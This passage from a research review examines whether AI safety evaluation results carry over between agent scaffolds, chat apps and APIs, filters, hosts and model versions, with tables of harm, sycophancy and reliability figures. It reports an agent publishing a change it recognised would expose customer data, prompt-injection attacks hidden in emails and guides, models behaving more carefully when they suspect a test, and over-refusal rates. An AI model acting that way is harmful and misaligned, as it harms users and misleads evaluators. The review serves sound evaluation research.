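| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code |
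|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.4% | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | not tested | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | not tested | 52.8% |

GLM-5.3's harm rate rose from 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent (a minimal scaffold) to 77.0% in Codex. A difference in competence doesn't explain the rise, because the model completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both scaffolds. A developer who tested it in Mini-SWE-agent and released it in Codex would underestimate its harm rate by almost 50 percentage points.

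Nine models ran in both Mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code, with similar average harm rates of 55.3% and 53.9%. But the harm rates of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max were about 14 percentage points higher in Claude Code, while those of the other seven were lower, by up to 12.4 points. If the two scaffolds' results are treated as separate samples, the Gail and Simon sums are about 19 and 16. Both exceed the critical value of 10.15 for nine groups, which indicates that the direction of the scaffold's effect differs between models. This reversal doesn't involve multiple-choice options, and it occurs in newer models too. The safest model was Qwen3.8-Max in Mini-SWE-agent and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

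Feng and colleagues suspect that some scaffolds push models to carry on when they should stop. Codex's prompt instructs the model to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 recognised that a requested change would expose customer data and considered pausing, but concluded that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out pausing, and published the change. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. The instruction can't explain all the differences between scaffolds, since Qwen3.7-Max did slightly better in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent. Nobody has yet tested the instruction's effect by removing it from Codex's prompt and rerunning these tasks. Feng's team switched off the permission checks in Codex and Claude Code, so people who leave them on may see less harm.

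### When one scaffold is safer for every model

Scaffold effects don't always reverse. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read, such as configuration guides and emails. Four models ran in three general-purpose scaffolds, with these attack success rates:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
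| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

All four models were safer in Nanobot than in OpenClaw, but the improvement ranged from 4 to 42 percentage points, so the average is a poor prediction for any one model. Some of the improvement may reflect lost competence, since DeepSeek completed 80% of users' legitimate tasks in Nanobot and 94.5% in OpenClaw. From OpenClaw to Hermes, DeepSeek became less safe and the other three models became safer.

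A few combinations of model and scaffold can dominate an average. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five research scaffolds. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any response was harmful. For requests that didn't disguise the harm, scaffolds raised the failure rate by an average of 9.5 percentage points across the 20 combinations, but half of the combinations showed no increase. GPT-5.2's failure rate went from 2% alone to 72% in a scaffold called DrugAgent. The failure rate of the newest model, GPT-6-Luna, didn't rise in any of the five scaffolds. GPT-5.5, one of the tested models, judged the responses, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers would work.

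One study does report a uniform effect. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine. All six called more reviews genuine after being asked to reconsider, being contradicted, or having to list reasons on both sides. But calling a review genuine isn't the same as agreeing with a user, and listing reasons on both sides involves no user opinion to agree with. The paper also gives the average rise after contradiction as 12.8 percentage points, but its results for the individual models average about 11.2.

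Rankings are somewhat more stable than rates, at least on some tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different scaffolds in capability tests. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the lower estimate is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.58). For safety, *SafetyRepro* found that choices such as the prompt template or scoring rule can reverse which of two models looks better on TruthfulQA, BBQ and XSTest, which Gringras also used. Some behaviour carries over between scaffolds. In *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test of unsafe add-ons for agents, GLM 5.1 often warned the user and finished the task safely in both Codex and Claude Code.

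A scaffold can also affect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a more realistic testing scaffold in which models could no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks from real deployment data. When asked, they could still identify the alignment tests, because the tasks themselves revealed that they were tests. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, it could appear safer in an artificial scaffold than in a real product, even with the same tools.

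## Do results from one deployment surface hold on another?

A scaffold is only part of what a product adds to a model. People may reach the "same" model through a chat app, an API, a coding tool or another company's website, and several other things can differ between them:

| What differs | How it can change the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's hidden instructions can make the model more cautious, warmer or more eager to finish a task |
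| Filters | They block some harmful requests or answers, and some harmless ones |
| Tools | Search and code execution give the model new information, hostile text to read and ways to act |
| Memory | Details from earlier chats can pull answers towards what the user already believes |
| Conversation length | A safeguard that works on the first message may fail on the twentieth |
| Model version | A company can change the model without changing its name |
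| Hosting | Compression, hardware and bugs can change what the model writes |

A filter that only blocks can't raise the unsafe rate, but any of the other differences between deployment surfaces could raise or lower it.

### Chat apps against APIs

Researchers mostly test models through APIs rather than the apps that the public mostly uses. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied primarily on APIs.

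Their own study sent the same prompts to four chatbots both ways. Most of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. An LLM judge checked whether the chatbot validated the user, softened its criticism or accepted the user's framing in 1,000 cases where Reddit had blamed the user. A fourth measure, moral sycophancy, needed no judge. The chatbot heard each of 1,000 conflicts from both sides, in separate chats, and counted as sycophantic if it cleared both people. These are the average rates over the four measures:

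| Chatbot | API | App | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% | +18.0 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% | +18.4 pp |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% | +10.3 pp |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% | −7.8 pp |

DeepSeek's fall comes entirely from moral sycophancy, which fell from 82.3% through the API to 43.0% in the app. On the other three measures, its app was about 3 points more sycophantic on average. But ChatGPT's moral sycophancy rose by 24.2 points in the app. Both changes are far too large to be chance. In the Gail and Simon test, the sum for each direction is above 200, against a critical value of 5.43 for four groups.

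It is less clear that DeepSeek's app has better judgment. A chatbot that blamed everybody would score 0% on moral sycophancy, so the app may just be more likely to find fault. The result still shows that no single correction can convert API rates to app rates.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, most of them tests of general ability. They turned off personalisation and sent each prompt to the app and the API within seconds of each other. Scores were 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps on average, but the gap varied widely. The largest gap was on moral sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse in the app. The correlation between the systems' API and app rankings averaged only 0.52 across the benchmarks.

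Outside testers can't currently reproduce the app by adjusting the API. Wang and colleagues copied publicly circulating versions of the app's system prompt into the API for five of the systems, but the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness settings didn't help either. The circulating prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and the companies may run slightly different models in their apps, which outsiders can't check.

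Studies may disagree even on whether a model does better in the app or through the API. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Instant did better on BBQ, the stereotype test, in the app (93.9%) than through the API (91.5%). *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for the same model with web search off, with 79.1% in the app and 81.9% through the API. Each study used about 200 questions, so either gap could be due to chance. The studies may also have tested different surfaces, since the first used paid accounts and the second used ChatGPT without logging in. The two API scores differ by almost 10 points, which is more than either gap between app and API, so testers should not compare one team's API result with another team's app result.

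Encarnación and colleagues also switched web search on and off. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, this reversed the gap:

| | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| Search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| Average | 84.6% | 85.2% |

On average, the two surfaces look nearly the same, but the API did better without search and worse with it. SafetyBench measures whether a model picks the right answer, not whether it refuses harmful requests, so search could affect refusals quite differently.

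Moving from chat to agent use can have a much larger effect, as it did for GPT-5.2 on harmful chemistry requests. The government institutes' joint exercises don't isolate this effect, because the models and tasks differed between the chat and agent tests.

### What a filter can hide

Suppose a model alone gives unsafe responses to a share $m$ of harmful requests, and a filter blocks a share $b$ of those responses. The product's unsafe rate is then

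$$r = m(1-b)$$

A model with $m = 20\%$ behind a filter that blocks 95% of unsafe responses has an unsafe rate of 1%, the same as a model with $m = 2\%$ behind a filter that blocks half. Testing the two products therefore wouldn't distinguish them, but without the filters, the first model gives unsafe responses ten times as often. The first product also depends more on its filter. If attackers learn to get half of the unsafe responses past each filter, $b$ falls to 50% for the first product and stays at 50% for the second, so their unsafe rates become 10% and 1%.

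Testing the model and the filter separately doesn't show how often the complete product fails. Suppose the model fails on 10% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10%. If the failures are independent, the product fails on 1%. If both fail on the same requests, perhaps those in a language neither handles well, it fails on 10%. Developers therefore need to test both the model alone and the complete product.

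A provider's filter can make results almost useless as evidence about a model. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a capability test, the provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Counting blocks as wrong answers would have given it a score of about 0.02. In a safety test, a block counts as a safe response, which makes the model look safer than it is.

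The perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in *AIR-BENCH Live* combine the effects of the model and its filter, whereas MLCommons grades Mistral Large separately with and without output moderation. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, so a low unsafe rate measured behind Fable's filters can't be reused for Mythos.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts an error message or an empty result as a refusal by the system and a written apology as a refusal by the model. This rule depends on what the provider chooses to show. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests biology research prompts, could not establish whether the refusals it got from Anthropic's API came from the model or from a filter in front of it. *UniSAFE*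 found no sign of working filters in any of the open models it tested, so a company that builds on one may have to supply its own.

In *RefusalBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 41.7% and 61.7% of harmless prompts, depending on the system prompt. But Anthropic's models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt (one with both peaceful and harmful uses) whatever the system prompt. Results on the riskier prompts might therefore carry over to a product with a new system prompt, while the rate of needless refusals would not.

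Filters can also behave differently in different languages. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai study, three language models answered 30 questions about asylum in English and Farsi. Three filters then scored each answer against a safety policy, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. The translation should have made no difference:

| Filter | What counted as a changed verdict | Share of verdicts that changed |
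|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 2 points or more on a 5-point scale | 0–3% |
| GPT-5-nano | pass to fail, or the reverse | 10–21% |
| Glider | 2 points or more on a 5-point scale | 36–53% |

FlowJudge's scores hardly moved, partly because it scored nearly everything leniently. A researcher fluent in both languages gave Mistral Small's answers an average of 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. With the English policy, FlowJudge gave them 4.20 and 4.65, so it rated the Farsi answers higher when the researcher had rated them lower. The sample is small and only one person supplied the human scores, but a company that launched in Farsi because of FlowJudge's consistency would be taking a real risk.

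### Long conversations

Most safety tests send the model a single message, but some users talk to a chatbot for hours. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in ChatGPT. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Two research assistants graded every reply for behaviour such as flattery, reinforcing a delusion or suggesting outside help.

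In the app, both models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different times. GPT-4o did this most often around the fourth turn, then less and less. GPT-5 started low and peaked near the end, when the simulated user's delusion had usually had more time to deepen. A test that stopped after four turns would have favoured GPT-4o, while an average over all 20 would have shown little difference.

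Results also differed between the API and the app here. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, while GPT-5 was slightly worse in the app. OpenAI's documentation presented these API versions as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT. Each combination had only 14 conversations and agreement between the graders was moderate, so the small GPT-5 difference is weak evidence, but the GPT-4o difference is harder to dismiss.

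These conversations got longer and more delusional at the same time, so they can't show which change affected the model. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) can help separate the two because it surrounds agents' harmful tasks with padding, which can be random text or material related to the task, so testers can vary the length while keeping the request the same. The study also had to change its judge for GPT-5, which often declined by offering a harmless alternative that the first judge didn't recognise as a refusal. The same problem could arise when comparing surfaces if refusals take a different form on one of them.

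Memory is harder to study. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that one conversation wouldn't affect the next, and Wang and colleagues switched memory off. This makes comparisons cleaner, but the results don't cover people who leave memory on.

### The same name at a different time

Two surfaces that give matching results today may not match next month. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with an earlier benchmark's results from August, using the same 14 opening prompts. The model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August and about the reverse in October, although the endpoint's name hadn't changed.

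*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim through the API and on the web. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web, close enough that a tester might have decided to check only one in future. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but most of the web scores were zero. Among other models, GPT-4.1 endorsed the claim more through the API (34.7 against 12.6), while Gemini 3 Pro endorsed it more on the web (35.7 against 15.0). These scores come from a single prompt, so they are better evidence that surfaces can diverge than of how much they usually do.

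### One model, many hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so buyers can often choose between many hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts with similar catalogues can offer different variants of a model and different limits on conversation length. According to *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), accuracy on harder tasks can differ by tens of percentage points between hosts of the same model, and price is a poor guide to which host is better.

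Those are differences in capability, but one likely cause, quantization, also affects safety. Hosts can save memory by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that cutting the weights from 16 bits to 4 weakened refusals in several families of open models. In one example, the compressed model gave complete attack instructions in reply to a plain request that the original had refused.

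A host's usual quality checks may miss changes in safety behaviour. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) cites earlier evidence that compressing a model can change its safety behaviour without showing up in ordinary task scores. It also examines whether batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together, can change refusals. A buyer relying on the original developer's safety results should at least ask the host which precision it uses, then rerun some harmful prompts there.

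One developer may serve the same model in several ways. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and in August and September 2025 three bugs lowered the quality of its answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one bug affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and that another came from a misconfiguration on only one kind of chip. Anthropic didn't report any effect on safety. But if a bug affecting 16% of requests had doubled a 1% unsafe rate on those requests, the overall rate would have risen only to 1.16%, a change few monitoring systems would detect.

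### When developers can reuse results

Developers have a reasonable case for reusing results because their surfaces often share one model, and most of what safety training teaches that model should carry over from one surface to another. Anthropic says it holds its different hardware platforms to "strict equivalence standards". Retesting is also slow, at least for outsiders. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that pace, one pass through the 28,659 questions in the original versions of six of their benchmarks would take 24 days, so they used 858. A developer can test its own product without such limits, so the time required is a weaker reason for it not to retest.

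An incident in 2026 shows that tests on one deployment surface can miss problems on another. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced a month of complaints to three changes in its coding tool and related products. The API was unaffected, so API tests alone could not have found the problem. One change was a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations and found a 3% drop on one of them. The changes reduced quality, not safety, but a harmful change to a system prompt could go undetected in the same way. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public version.

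The evidence needed to reuse a result depends on what the product adds to the model. If it adds only a filter that blocks, the model's unsafe rate without the filter is an upper limit for the product on the same requests, so the developer can safely reuse it. The developer can't reuse a low rate measured with the filter for the model without it, because the unfiltered rate could be much higher.

If the product also changes the system prompt, tools or memory, there is no such shortcut. The developer should run the same harmful prompts on both surfaces and test for equivalence within a margin fixed beforehand. It should test each model and each serious type of harm separately, since a 39-point change in one measure did not show up in DeepSeek's average. The comparison should include long conversations if the product allows them. The developer should also repeat it when either surface changes,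 which requires a record of the changes.

### What the EU Code requires

Companies can follow a voluntary EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code was published on July 10, 2025, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of the most advanced models, not to AI systems built on them. It nevertheless includes a principle of "contextual risk assessment", which Appendix 3.2 makes more concrete. According to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must draw out a model's abilities with methods that match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects the model to be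 used, for example by adapting the scaffold, tools and prompts. A developer that expects customers to use a model mainly as a coding agent would therefore struggle to justify testing it only with single chat messages. But the rule requires developers to evaluate the model under realistic conditions, not to test every product separately.

The Code also lets developers use evidence from one model for another in some cases. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluations unless the developer can't find a qualified evaluator or can show, partly through comparable benchmark performance, that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website explains that developers also don't have to publish summaries of their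 safety frameworks and model reports for "similarly safe or safer" models.

Comparable benchmark scores from only one surface are weak grounds for this exemption. Two models can score alike behind the same strong filter but behave very differently without it, or score alike through an API but differently in an app. A developer could make a much better case by comparing the models with and without the filters, in the kinds of product where it expects people to use them.

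## Can tested conditions speak for untested ones?

Developers can't retest a model in every product that customers will build on it, so some safety claims have to cover untested conditions. To claim that the unsafe rate averages 2% across four named scaffolds, a tester only needs enough runs in those four. To claim the same about "scaffolds like these", the tester also needs a reason to think the four represent the rest.

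Random sampling gives the best grounds for applying results to untested conditions. A company that sells access to a model could list the products built on it, draw 30 at random and test those. The results would support a claim about the whole list, though not about products launched later. Usually, testers choose scaffolds because they are popular or easy to install, and then have to assume exchangeability, meaning that nothing they know about the untested scaffolds gives them a reason to expect different results. That assumption would have failed for the Indian-language model Sarvam-M. Its sycophancy looked normal in 33 languages but not in five others, and testers had a reason to expect different results in those five because the training data barely covered them.

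Psychometricians call a set of conditions, such as scaffolds or languages, a facet. As *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* explains, a facet is random if another set of conditions of the same size would have worked just as well. It is fixed if the claim covers only the tested conditions.

The same choice arises with prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly the questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). Suppose a chatbot always fails on 4 of 200 harmful prompts and never on the others. Its unsafe rate on that benchmark is exactly 2%, however many times the prompts are rerun. But the 200 prompts are a sample of the harmful requests people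 could write, and the 95% interval for its unsafe rate on such requests in general is roughly 1% to 5%. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### Splitting up the variation in scores

Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet, then uses the estimates to work out how reliable a particular claim would be. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. Suppose several models attempt the same tasks in the same scaffolds. The score of model $m$ in scaffold $a$ on task $t$ is a sum of parts:

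$$X_{mat} = \mu + M_m + A_a + T_t + (MA)_{ma} + (MT)_{mt} + (AT)_{at} + e_{mat}$$

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mu$ | the overall average |
| $M$ | how much better this model does than the average model |
| $A$ | how much this scaffold raises every model's score |
| $T$ | how easy this task is for everyone |
| $MA$ | how much this model gains from this scaffold in particular |
| $MT$ | how much better this model does on this task in particular |
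| $AT$ | how much this scaffold helps on this task in particular |
| $e$ | everything else, including chance |

Each part except $\mu$ has a variance, such as $\sigma^2_M$ for the models. If the tester ranks models by their average score over $n_a$ scaffolds and $n_t$ tasks, the reliability of the ranking is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_a n_t}}$$

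The numerator is the variation the tester wants to measure, and the extra terms in the denominator are errors that can change the order of the models. The scaffold part $A$ doesn't appear because a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves their order unchanged. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured averages and the averages they would get over all scaffolds and tasks of the same kind.

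More tasks can't remove all of the error. As $n_t$ grows without limit, the last two terms disappear and the reliability approaches a ceiling:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MA}/n_a}$$

With a model variance of 1 and a model-scaffold variance of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.67 for one scaffold and 0.89 for four. If scores follow a normal distribution, a tester who uses one scaffold will put two randomly chosen models in the wrong order about one time in five, no matter how many tasks they run. With four scaffolds, this happens about one time in nine.

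The formula changes with the claim. When a buyer wants to rank finished systems, each a model in its own scaffold, $A$ and $MA$ are part of what is being measured, so reliability approaches 1 as tasks are added. When the claim is about absolute scores, such as an unsafe rate, $A$ counts as error too. If its variance is 0.3, the ceiling for one scaffold falls from 0.67 to $1/(1+0.5+0.3) = 0.56$.

Reliability can be low even when measurement is good, if the models differ little. If the variance between models in the example were 0.1 instead of 1, the ceiling for one scaffold would be 0.17. A developer releasing a single model should therefore look at the size of the error terms rather than the reliability.

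*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the theory to LLM judges, using simulated scores for 120 short texts by learners of English. Three judges each scored every text five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions. A single judge with a single wording was very consistent from run to run, at about 0.93. But when its scores were taken to represent those of any suitable judge and wording, their reliability was only 0.74 for ranking the texts and 0.67 for absolute scores. Using five runs instead of one raised the reliability of the ranking only to 0.78, while four runs spread over two judges and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

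Treating the three judges as a fixed facet raised the reliability of their combined ranking from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure supports claims only about those three judges. Kishore had also given all three a bias towards longer texts, which the reliability figures did not reveal. Similarly, a set of safety judges that all accept harmful answers that begin with a warning could look highly reliable.

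### What agent leaderboards can rank

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies these methods to nearly 30,000 runs on nine public benchmarks that test agents on work such as fixing software and browsing the web. The reliability of the rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. A buyer can therefore trust these leaderboards much more when choosing a finished agent than when choosing a model to use in their own scaffold.

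Because of this ceiling, even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, reliability would go from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds, so the variance estimates are also uncertain. In Kishore's example, which had only three judges, the estimated variance in severity between them was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

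Pooling benchmarks helps much more. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability of the model ranking rises from about 0.44 on one benchmark to 0.75 when the tasks come from all nine. The reason is that a model may be unusually good at one benchmark, perhaps because its developer trained it on similar tasks. A tester who uses only that benchmark can't tell this special strength from general ability, but over nine benchmarks such strengths partly cancel out. With $n_b$ benchmarks and $N$ tasks in total, the error variance is

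$$\frac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a} + \frac{\sigma^2_{MB} + \sigma^2_{MAB}/n_a}{n_b} + \frac{c}{N}$$

where $\sigma^2_{MB}$ is the variance of models' special strengths on particular benchmarks, $\sigma^2_{MAB}$ is the variance of strengths that also depend on the scaffold, and $c$ collects the errors tied to single tasks. Spreading the same $N$ tasks over more benchmarks shrinks the middle term and leaves the others alone. Working back from 0.44 and 0.75, the middle term makes up roughly five sixths of the error when there is only one benchmark.

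Pooling can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, and a balanced selection of tasks would give comparable reliability for about $19,000.

This is a good argument for pooling when ranking models by general ability, but it doesn't help with a safety bound, because a bound has to cover the specific strengths and weaknesses that cancel out in the average. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* also found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. It found an 84% probability that scaffolds differed more than models did in which tasks they helped with. A new scaffold can therefore change which tasks fail without changing the average score.

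### Predicting combinations that nobody has run

A developer may have tested a model in one scaffold and a scaffold with another model, and want to know how the two will do together. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, studied this with public results from two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Bulut's model of the probability $p$ that an agent solves task $j$ is

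$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_m + \theta_s + \delta_{ms} - \beta_j$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_s$ is what the scaffold adds, $\beta_j$ is the task's difficulty and $\delta_{ms}$ is a pair effect, the extra gain or loss for this model in this scaffold. These are the shares of the variation in agents' ability:

| Data | Agent runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
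| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

In the crossed runs, every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold runs at least two models. These runs are more trustworthy than the full SWE-bench data, where 93 of 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a model has run in only one scaffold, and that scaffold has run only that model, no analysis can separate the model's effect on the results from the scaffold's. Even the 81% is uncertain, with an interval from 54% to 93%, because it is based on ten models and ten scaffolds.

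To test predictions, Bulut hid some runs and estimated their scores from the others:

| What the other runs included | Average error, SWE-bench Verified | Average error, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both the model and the scaffold | 7.4 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Only one of them | 11.2 pp | 10.9 pp |
| Neither | 11.7 pp | 19.6 pp |

The SWE-bench figure in the top row covers only pairs that the other runs didn't include. These errors are small for scores that range from near zero to almost 80%. But simply using the same model's average score in other scaffolds did about as well, missing by 7.2 points on SWE-bench and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench, so knowing the scaffold added little or nothing. The predictions work mainly because models that score well in one scaffold tend to score well in others.

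Bad data can look like an interaction. Two of the SWE-bench runs had broken files, one of which marked every task as unsolved even though the team had reported a score of 69.6%. Leaving these two runs in would have made the variance of the pair effect more than five times as large. When Bulut predicted a new run of a pair already in the data, the 95% interval contained the true ability only 58% of the time, so runs with the same labels often differed in some way that the labels didn't record.

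### Do model and scaffold effects simply add up?

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, leave out the pair effect and assume that an agent's ability is its model's ability plus its scaffold's. On SWE-bench Verified, their method predicted which tasks an unseen model-scaffold pair would solve with an AUC of 0.930. The same kind of statistical model fitted to all the data, including the results it was meant to predict, reached only 0.949. They conclude that the two abilities add up without interactions, but warn that this may change as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

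*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same leaderboard. It compared models that had run in the same two scaffolds and tested whether the gap between the scaffolds depended on the model. The dependence was significant in six of nine tests after correction for multiple testing. EPAM's agent solved 95 more of the 500 tasks than the SWE-agent scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. It also beat the Agentless scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o, a swing of 15.1 percentage points.

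Both results have weaknesses. Ge and colleagues' high AUC is weak evidence that abilities add up, because some tasks are hard for every agent. Bulut found that within a single run, ranking the tasks by how many other agents had solved them gave an AUC of 0.92 without any information about the agent.

The 15.1-point swing that Liu and colleagues report between EPAM and Agentless depends on which version of EPAM's agent is counted. They averaged EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Using only the weakest submission would shrink the swing to about 2 points, and using only the strongest would raise it to about 25. Some of the apparent interaction between model and scaffold may therefore be a difference between versions of one scaffold. The teams also chose their own models and tuned their scaffolds to them, so the data can't show what caused the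 gaps.

Bulut's analysis mostly reconciles the two. The pair effect clearly differs from zero on both benchmarks, as Liu and colleagues would expect, but it is small enough that predictions without it are still good. Model rankings were also more stable than scaffold rankings. When two models had run in the same two scaffolds, their order reversed between scaffolds in only 2 of 15 comparisons, and the gaps were small in both.

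A pair effect that is small for predicting coding scores could still be too large for a safety bound. On SWE-bench, the standard deviation of the pair effect is 0.54 on the log-odds scale. Nobody has estimated this figure for unsafe rates. If it were the same, a pair with a predicted unsafe rate of 2% would have a true rate of about 3.4% at one standard deviation above the average pair effect and about 5.7% at two.

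### Why the safety evidence is weaker

All of these results come from capability tests, which measure whether an agent can do a job. A model that writes good code in one scaffold will probably write good code in another, because both require the same skills. Whether it refuses a harmful request depends more on the model's other instructions, such as a system prompt to keep going until the task is done.

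The closest safety counterpart comes from Gringras, who calculated how reliably an average over four safety benchmarks and four ways of running the model (direct calls and three scaffolds) would rank models. The estimated reliability was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is so wide mainly because only five models had complete results, and it is compatible with anything from a worthless ranking to a very good one. The estimate also depends heavily on analysis choices. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and to 0.37 if the analysis includes a sixth model with incomplete results.

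The main obstacle was that models' relative safety depended on the benchmark. This interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 59% of the variance in the analysis, so a model that resisted stereotypes well might not resist flattery well. Even with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected reliability is only 0.51. Gringras concludes that these data don't justify basing a release decision on a single combined safety score. That seems right even if the true reliability turns out to be high.

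Gringras also divided up the variation in all 60,112 individual answers:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model and benchmark together | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold and benchmark together | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model and scaffold together | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

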